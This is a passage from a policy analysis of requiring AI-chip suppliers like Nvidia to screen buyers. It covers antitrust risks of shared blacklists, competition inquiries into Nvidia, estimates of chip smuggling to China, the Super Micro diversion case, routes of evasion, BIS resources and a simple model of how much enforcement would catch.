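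If BIS came to rely on Nvidia's staff to vet buyers and on its software to find chips, the agency might worry about anything that weakened the company, including competition. Something similar happened with AT&T. In an antitrust case that ended in 1956, the company kept its equipment maker, Western Electric, with the Defense Department's support. In 1981 the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the Justice Department to drop a later case because military communications depended on AT&T's network. The Justice Department continued, and AT&T agreed in January 1982 to be broken up.

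Nvidia already has powerful supporters in government for other reasons. When Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, the fall in Nvidia's shares contributed to one of the US stock market's worst weeks since the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang gives Democrats another 2028 target* (Cooper and Kinnard, 2026). President Trump then persuaded the board to take Huang back. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump was worried about the market and about losing the AI race to China. Trump also held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia investments at the end of 2025.

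The board said that input from senior US officials had made it confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk (Mollman, in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). At the time, federal investigators were still looking into possible smuggling of Nvidia's chips. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, objected that the rich and powerful should not escape export controls "just because it props up the stock price".

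The episode shows how far a government may go to help a company of Nvidia's size. It does not show that officials protect Nvidia because they regulate through it, since Trump had other reasons to step in, but relying on Nvidia to enforce safety rules would give officials one more reason to protect it. Kirkwood expects that governments wanting Nvidia's chips for their own AI plans may drop their competition cases against it.

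The US Justice Department has not done so yet. It has kept its antitrust inquiry open and recently subpoenaed Nvidia in the separate smuggling investigation, though as a witness, not a suspect, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). The government could limit its dependence by accepting location checks from any supplier, as the Chip Security Act would, and by keeping the records itself.

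### Shared blacklists

A shared blacklist would stop a smuggler refused by one supplier from trying another. Under American law, however, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is a group boycott, which may break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Nvidia and AMD can each refuse a buyer independently, but they take a legal risk if they agree to do so.

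Courts condemn some boycotts without considering their benefits. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court indicated that this treatment generally suits groups that have market power or control something a company needs to compete. Otherwise, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The big chip designers together control nearly all the supply, so their legal risk would be greatest if they blacklisted a cloud company that competed with one of them. A court would probably be more willing to consider their reasons if they had blacklisted an ordinary customer for smuggling.

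Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), the Supreme Court held that dress designers could not enforce the law themselves by boycotting shops that sold copies of their designs, even if the copying was illegal. *Radiant Burners* (1961) is closer to AI safety. A manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval, using tests influenced by the manufacturer's competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead. A group of chip suppliers that certified AI developers could face a similar claim.

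Competing suppliers face less antitrust risk when they share facts about a buyer than when they agree on how to respond. In 1925, the Supreme Court let cement makers exchange information about builders who used contracts to obtain more cement than they were entitled to, because the makers had not agreed on how to respond. Chip suppliers could probably tell one another that a buyer had forged its lease. Their lawyers might still advise against it, because if several suppliers refused to sell to that buyer soon afterwards, it could look as if they had agreed to do so.

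Congress could remove this risk by statute. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain government-approved voluntary agreements for national defence. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not serve the purpose, and the defence fails if a company acted in order to break antitrust law.

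A chip law could let suppliers warn each other about a buyer by sharing its name, owners, address and evidence of wrongdoing, but not prices or delivery plans. Each warning could expire after 30 days unless the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed it, and a confirmed warning would bind every seller. Suppliers would then not need to agree among themselves, because each would be obeying the law.

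### The competition inquiries into Nvidia

No authority in the table has announced a final decision that Nvidia abused its position in AI chips.

| Authority | What it is examining | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **United States:** Justice Department | Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips | Open, with no charges announced |
| **EU:** European Commission | Possible abuses in the GPU market | Informal questions since 2023, with no formal case announced |
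| **France:** Autorité de la concurrence | Nvidia's conduct, following a raid on its offices in 2023 | Open and, according to the regulator in July, near its end |
| **China:** State Administration for Market Regulation | Nvidia's compliance with conditions on its purchase of Mellanox | Reportedly dropped after a trade deal in 2025 |

The American inquiry began under President Biden. Kirkwood writes that officials worried that Nvidia penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips and gave better prices and supply to buyers who used only Nvidia's. The inquiry was still active in mid-November 2026, according to a Semafor report relayed in DoNews' *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (2026).

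Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the department is also examining whether Nvidia arranged its deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid an antitrust review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. In October the department was asking about Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Officials want to know whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt its rivals.

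The head of investigations at France's competition regulator gave no date for a ruling in its Nvidia case (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). In a 2024 study of the AI market, the regulator had warned of the industry's dependence on CUDA. Kirkwood says the study found that Nvidia was probably abusing its dominance, but a market study identifies risks and does not decide whether a company has broken the law. On 4 December 2026, France hosted a meeting of the G7's competition authorities on the key inputs for AI (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*).

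The Chinese case looks more like part of a trade dispute. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator opened its investigation in December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its chip controls. It announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, during trade talks between the two governments. In November 2025 the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, and Kirkwood reported the following month that China had dropped the Nvidia investigation.

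The complaint may have had merit despite its timing. Nvidia had promised to supply Chinese customers, and US law later forbade it to sell them its best chips. A safety law could put suppliers in the same position if it required them to refuse foreign buyers whom another government expected them to serve.

### Which companies a rule should bind

The duty could apply only to dominant suppliers, to every company above a certain volume of computing power, or to everyone who sells accelerators. The table assumes a volume threshold of 100,000 H100 equivalents a year.

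| Who must comply | Who escapes | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominant suppliers** | Google, Amazon, AMD, start-ups and independent resellers | Nvidia bears the cost, and its rivals gain the buyers who dislike being checked |
| **Companies above the threshold** | Start-ups and small resellers, and large designers' in-house chips if the law counts only sales | Start-ups avoid the cost until they grow |
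| **All sellers** | Companies that make chips only for themselves | The smallest sellers pay the most in proportion to their sales |

A rule for dominant suppliers would burden Nvidia's competitors the least, but an unsafe developer could easily avoid it by buying TPUs. The government would also have to prove that Nvidia was dominant, which could take years in court. A threshold based on volume is quicker to apply. Nvidia's customers paid roughly $16,600 for an H100's worth of computing power in 2025. At that price, a supplier just above the threshold would have sales of about $1.7 billion. The $50 million compliance cost would be 3% of those sales, compared with 10% for the smaller start-up. Congress could phase in the duties so that a growing company did not face the whole cost at once.

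All three rules need to address in-house chips. If the law covered only sales, OpenAI would need a safety certificate to buy 50,000 accelerators, while Google could install 50,000 of its own TPUs for the same purpose without one. This would be unfair to OpenAI and would do nothing about the risks of Google's models. It would also reward developers for designing their own chips, which only the richest can afford. The law should therefore count the chips a company installs for itself and require the same certificate for them. Google can't credibly screen itself, so someone else would have to decide whether it qualifies.

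The threshold would also let smugglers buy from companies below it. A start-up just under the threshold could fill Order B, the Malaysian cloud provider's order for 5,000 chips, about 20 times a year if each chip were as powerful as an H100. It would make sense to require every seller to look up the buyer in an official register, since a lookup costs very little, and to require audits and detailed reports only from companies above the threshold.

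### A public certifier

Having a public body issue the certificates would reduce several of these problems. It could judge every buyer by the same published standard and see confidential plans without passing them to Nvidia. Suppliers would not need a private blacklist, and the government would depend less on Nvidia's judgement. The public body could also waive its fees for universities and start-ups.

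Large companies would still try to influence the standard. They have more staff to send to consultations, and they may argue for tests they already pass. If the certifier required the specific data that Nvidia's software collects, for example, AMD might have to copy the software before its customers could qualify. The certifier should specify what a supplier has to prove, such as the country a chip is in, and let each company choose how to prove it.

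Even if OpenAI and a competitor qualified for a certificate on the same day, Nvidia could still deliver chips to OpenAI six months earlier. To prevent that, the certifier or a competition authority would need the power to change the order of deliveries.

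## Evasion and its effect on the duties

A buyer whom Nvidia refuses may still buy smuggled chips, rent chips, buy from a supplier the rules don't cover, or get the same result with less computation. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from US export controls on China. Some of those evading a safety law would be different, but the law would rely on much the same suppliers, middlemen and inspectors.

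### Counting smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, forecast that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands or tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. That forecast looked too low by June 2025, when *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024.

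Smugglers don't publish sales figures, so CNAS estimated their sales by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled. Journalists can find the sellers because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and the sellers advertise. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reuses the CNAS inputs of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. The geometric means, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give a total of 120,000 chips. The uncertainty comes mainly from the sales per seller, where the top of the range is nearly 60 times the bottom.

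Epoch AI also worked from the other end of the trade. It listed the cases in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had left the legitimate supply chain, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it for cases that nobody had discovered. A simplified version of the calculation is:

total smuggled = amount alleged × share that reached China ÷ share discovered

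If half of the alleged amount reached China and investigators had discovered a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 564,000 H100 equivalents. With a discovery rate of 10% it would be 1.4 million, and with 80% it would be 176,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar range for this method. Its central guess of a discovery rate of about 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the result depends heavily on whether chip smuggling is about as hard to detect as those crimes.

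The table shows Epoch AI's combined estimates beside those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, which extended the CNAS figure to 2025. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| **CNAS, 2024** | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| **Epoch AI, 2024** | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| **ChinaTalk, 2025** | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
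| **Epoch AI, 2025** | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| **Epoch AI, both years** | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because the later ones draw on CNAS. Trade statistics are a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with smuggling through Malaysia on the scale of the other estimates.

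Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

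Chinese companies also bought chips through foreign subsidiaries after the United States stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. A chip industry source told Reuters that they bought hundreds of thousands, as Aaj News' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* reports. BIS maintains that such sales had needed a licence since 2023, according to Tolomia (2026) in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*. The figure could rival the whole smuggling estimate, but it rests on one unnamed person and covers a different period, and the chips may have stayed in data centres outside China. Adding it to Epoch AI's total would therefore combine counts of two different things.

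#### Small for the industry, large for one buyer

Epoch AI's central estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The 480,000 H100 equivalents smuggled in 2025 were about 13% of what the five largest suppliers shipped in the third quarter alone. Losing these sales would barely affect Nvidia.

Smuggled chips matter far more in China, where they made up roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Together they provided about as much computing power as the developer xAI had at the time.

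### The Super Micro case

The largest case in Epoch AI's list involves the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw (its co-founder), Ruei-Tsang Chang (a manager in its Taiwan office) and Ting-Wei Sun (a contractor). The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the company sent large quantities of them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

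Most of this is still allegation. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, is cooperating with investigators and says its current top management did not know about the scheme.

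Prosecutors widened the case on 8 December 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names another defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleges that the group also diverted servers for Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying in 2025. Shao is at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The new charges complicate Epoch AI's estimate, which treats Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases that together account for almost 90% of the computing power on its list. If some of the same servers appear in both, Epoch AI has counted them twice.

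Super Micro's compliance staff audited the Southeast Asian buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived them with false records and thousands of non-working replica servers, and later tried to pass a Commerce Department inspection the same way. If this is true, people inside the company defeated the screening because they wanted the sales. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people over similar exports, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). A duty on suppliers has to allow for employees who help the buyer evade screening. Location checks on the chips themselves would help, because a replica lacks the secret key needed to answer them.

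### Four ways that computing power escapes

#### Resale after an honest sale

A buyer can pass every check honestly and resell the chips two years later. Nvidia has no part in the resale and may never hear of it. Epoch AI's estimate does not separate resales from purchases by front companies, so it does not show how common resales are.

Some of the trade is in small lots. A seller in China told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, at about $30,000 each. A supplier that investigated only large orders would miss orders of this size.

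Second-hand chips will probably become a bigger problem as owners replace their hardware. Suppose the American developer in Order A has a safety certificate, buys its 50,000 accelerators and sells them in 2030. The buyer might be an American company with no certificate, and the sale would not break export law. A safety law would have to make the developer check the buyer in the official register, just as Nvidia checked the developer before the first sale.

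#### Renting instead of buying

In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and planned to take the models home. Fortune (2025) repeated the Wall Street Journal's report and said Malaysia's government was looking into it. The chips did not have to enter China, and renting them was generally legal at the time.

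ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including rented ones, out of about 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 2 million were inside the country, including smuggled chips. The difference would be about 800,000 rented H100 equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. This figure is very rough, because the two estimates use different methods and ChinaTalk's ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that cloud companies do not publish how much compute China rents or, as far as its author knows, report it to the US government.

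The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for large Chinese tenants, but a domestic safety law would have the same gap unless it covered rentals. If Nvidia refused Order A because the developer had no certificate, the developer could rent 50,000 chips from an American cloud company that had bought them lawfully. The refusal would then have cost the developer some money and perhaps delayed it by a few months.

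#### Switching to another supplier

Buyers would switch to Google and AMD if a law covered only Nvidia, but they would have few alternatives if it covered every American supplier. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents for Huawei, which is about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

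Huawei's output is small for a whole market, but it would give a single developer a lot of computing power. It is equivalent to 62,000 B300s, or about 155,000 H100s at roughly 2.5 H100s per B300. A developer with all of Huawei's chips could perform 10^25 operations in about two days at 40% utilisation. Chinese companies want these chips, so an American developer would struggle to buy many. A Chinese developer could train a dangerous model on them without dealing with any company covered by American law.

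A rich developer can also design its own chips. This takes years and still requires foundry capacity, so it offers little help after a sudden refusal to sell. Over a decade, however, it could be a very effective way to avoid a permanent duty, unless the law also covers in-house chips.

#### Needing less computing power

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies greatly with the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

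After a 13-fold fall in cost, developers may still need more than one-thirteenth as many chips, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between AI companies. Neither changes how much computation an answer takes. If cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of 2 and lower profit margins for a factor of 1.5, the computation per answer would have fallen by a factor of 13 ÷ (2 × 1.5), or a little over 4.

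Even counting operations can mislead, because memory and the connections between chips also affect how fast a model runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Export limits based on operations per second do not capture that difference.

The 13-fold figure also measures the cost of using a model, whereas most proposed safety thresholds apply to training. A developer can lower the cost of use by training a smaller model for longer, which increases the computation used in training.

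Training has been getting more efficient too, though the prices charged to users don't show how fast. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. To keep covering models with that ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold and check many more buyers. Meanwhile, faster chips would push ordinary data centres over the old threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

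This process ends with hardware that no supplier duty could sensibly cover. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. Developers still had to train those models on much larger clusters, and a duty on suppliers can help at that stage. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, screening accelerator buyers cannot reverse the release.

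### Do controls help foreign chip makers?

Opponents of chip controls argue that every buyer an American supplier turns away becomes a customer for somebody else. They say that Huawei then gets revenue, programmers learn to use its software, and the United States eventually loses its influence over who has chips. This mechanism is plausible and can be tested against China's purchases.

China's response to looser American controls weakens the argument that the controls were the main reason for its chip industry. If they were, relaxing them should have brought buyers back to Nvidia. In July 2025 the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and China then restricted imports. China also blocked domestic sales of the more powerful H200 after Washington relaxed its policy in 2026. Its government evidently wants to protect its own chip makers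 whether or not American chips are available. This evidence doesn't refute the argument, because the earlier American bans may have hardened China's policy by showing how suddenly supply could stop.

Huawei's output has not caught up with Nvidia's yet. Epoch AI thinks it could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. Huawei could do better than that if a Chinese company supplied it with high-bandwidth memory. But the United States and its allies also restrict the memory and chipmaking machines that China can import, and those restrictions limit Huawei's output even as the chip controls push customers toward it.

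A safety duty might affect friendly countries differently. If France or India thought American conditions too intrusive, it could fund a chip designer and have TSMC make the chips. China's experience is poor evidence of how quickly that would happen. Setting conditions that foreign buyers consider reasonable would reduce the risk, and so would having an international body issue the certificates.

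### A simple coverage model

A rough way to combine these losses is to multiply two shares:

violations stopped = share of relevant computing power covered × share of violations caught

Relevant computing power means all chips a developer could use to train a dangerous model, including rented and in-house chips. The table uses 10% and 80%, the ends of Epoch AI's main range for the share of smuggling that is discovered.

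| | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Nvidia only | All large American suppliers and cloud companies |
| **Computing power covered** | 60% | 95% |
| **Violations caught** | 10% | 80% |
| **Violations stopped** | 6% | 76% |

In the pessimistic case, wider coverage would achieve little by itself. Raising coverage from 60% to 95% would increase the share of violations stopped from 6% to 9.5%. Keeping coverage at 60% but raising the share caught from 10% to 40% would increase it to 24%. A law that covers every supplier but leaves inspections as they are may therefore achieve less than its supporters expect.

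Both cases are too generous in one respect, because Epoch AI counts smuggling as discovered even if the chips reached China long before. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case had allegedly been gone for about ten months when prosecutors announced the charges. If only half of the discovered violations were found in time to stop them, the optimistic result would fall from 76% to 38%.

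The model also assumes that violators choose suppliers in the same proportions as everyone else, but violators will look for whichever supplier asks the fewest questions. If only 20% of violators bought from Nvidia after the law took effect, the pessimistic result would be 20% × 10%, or 2%.

### BIS's staff and budget

The share of evasion caught depends heavily on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), at least for exports. In 2024 the agency had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of $191 million. A single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS staff divide their time between chips and thousands of other products, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

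Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the following year. That is about three-quarters more, but still less than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025. Congress has not enacted the proposed figure, and new investigators would take time to hire and train.

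The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2025) that the Commerce Department lacked the resources to track chips around the world, and he expected limited numbers to keep reaching China through Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere. A bigger budget would help, as would reports from suppliers if BIS has the staff to read them. The drug distributors' history suggests that companies neglect their duties when they don't expect anyone to check.

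*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that BIS is now putting more emphasis on enforcement and talking less with industry. This could make screening worse, because a company that cannot get an answer about a confusing rule may refuse honest buyers or guess wrongly.

More money for BIS would not help with domestic sales such as Order A, and an expert in shipping records may know little about testing AI models. The body that issued safety certificates would need its own inspectors.

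### What a partial barrier can do

Stopping only some shipments can still make chip smuggling unprofitable. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times their normal price. If a smuggler buys chips for $37,000 each and resells them for $74,000, he loses money on average once inspectors seize more than half of his shipments, even before counting fines, transport or prison. At a resale price of $55,500, he loses money once they seize more than a third. Charges brought a year after a sale don't have this effect on that shipment, though they may deter other smugglers.

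Delay also helps, because a developer that has to spend six months looking for chips will start its training run later, giving others more time to study the risks and prepare defences. An evader may also leave a trail through banks, freight companies and customs offices, as the trade records show. A merely careless developer would probably find it easier to get the safety certificate than to evade the requirement.

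These benefits are much smaller when one determined actor is enough to cause a disaster. If ten groups independently try to evade the rules and each has an 80% chance of being stopped, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. CNAS wrote in 2023 that ideally only tens or hundreds of chips would be smuggled into China each year, well below what a single AI laboratory needs. Every estimate since then has been at least hundreds of times higher.

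The number of chips an evader needs depends on the size of the training run. To perform 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 3,200 H100s. If the authorities had recovered 99% of the 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate, the remaining 6,600 would have been enough for two such runs at once. A cluster of 3,200 chips would draw about 4 megawatts, which is available in many ordinary industrial buildings.

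A run of 10^27 operations in the same time would need about 320,000 H100s and 400 megawatts, the output of a small power station. That is nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years, and someone would have to collect the chips from many sellers, connect them and find enough power. Supplier duties have a much better chance of stopping a run of that size, or at least of alerting a government before it finishes.
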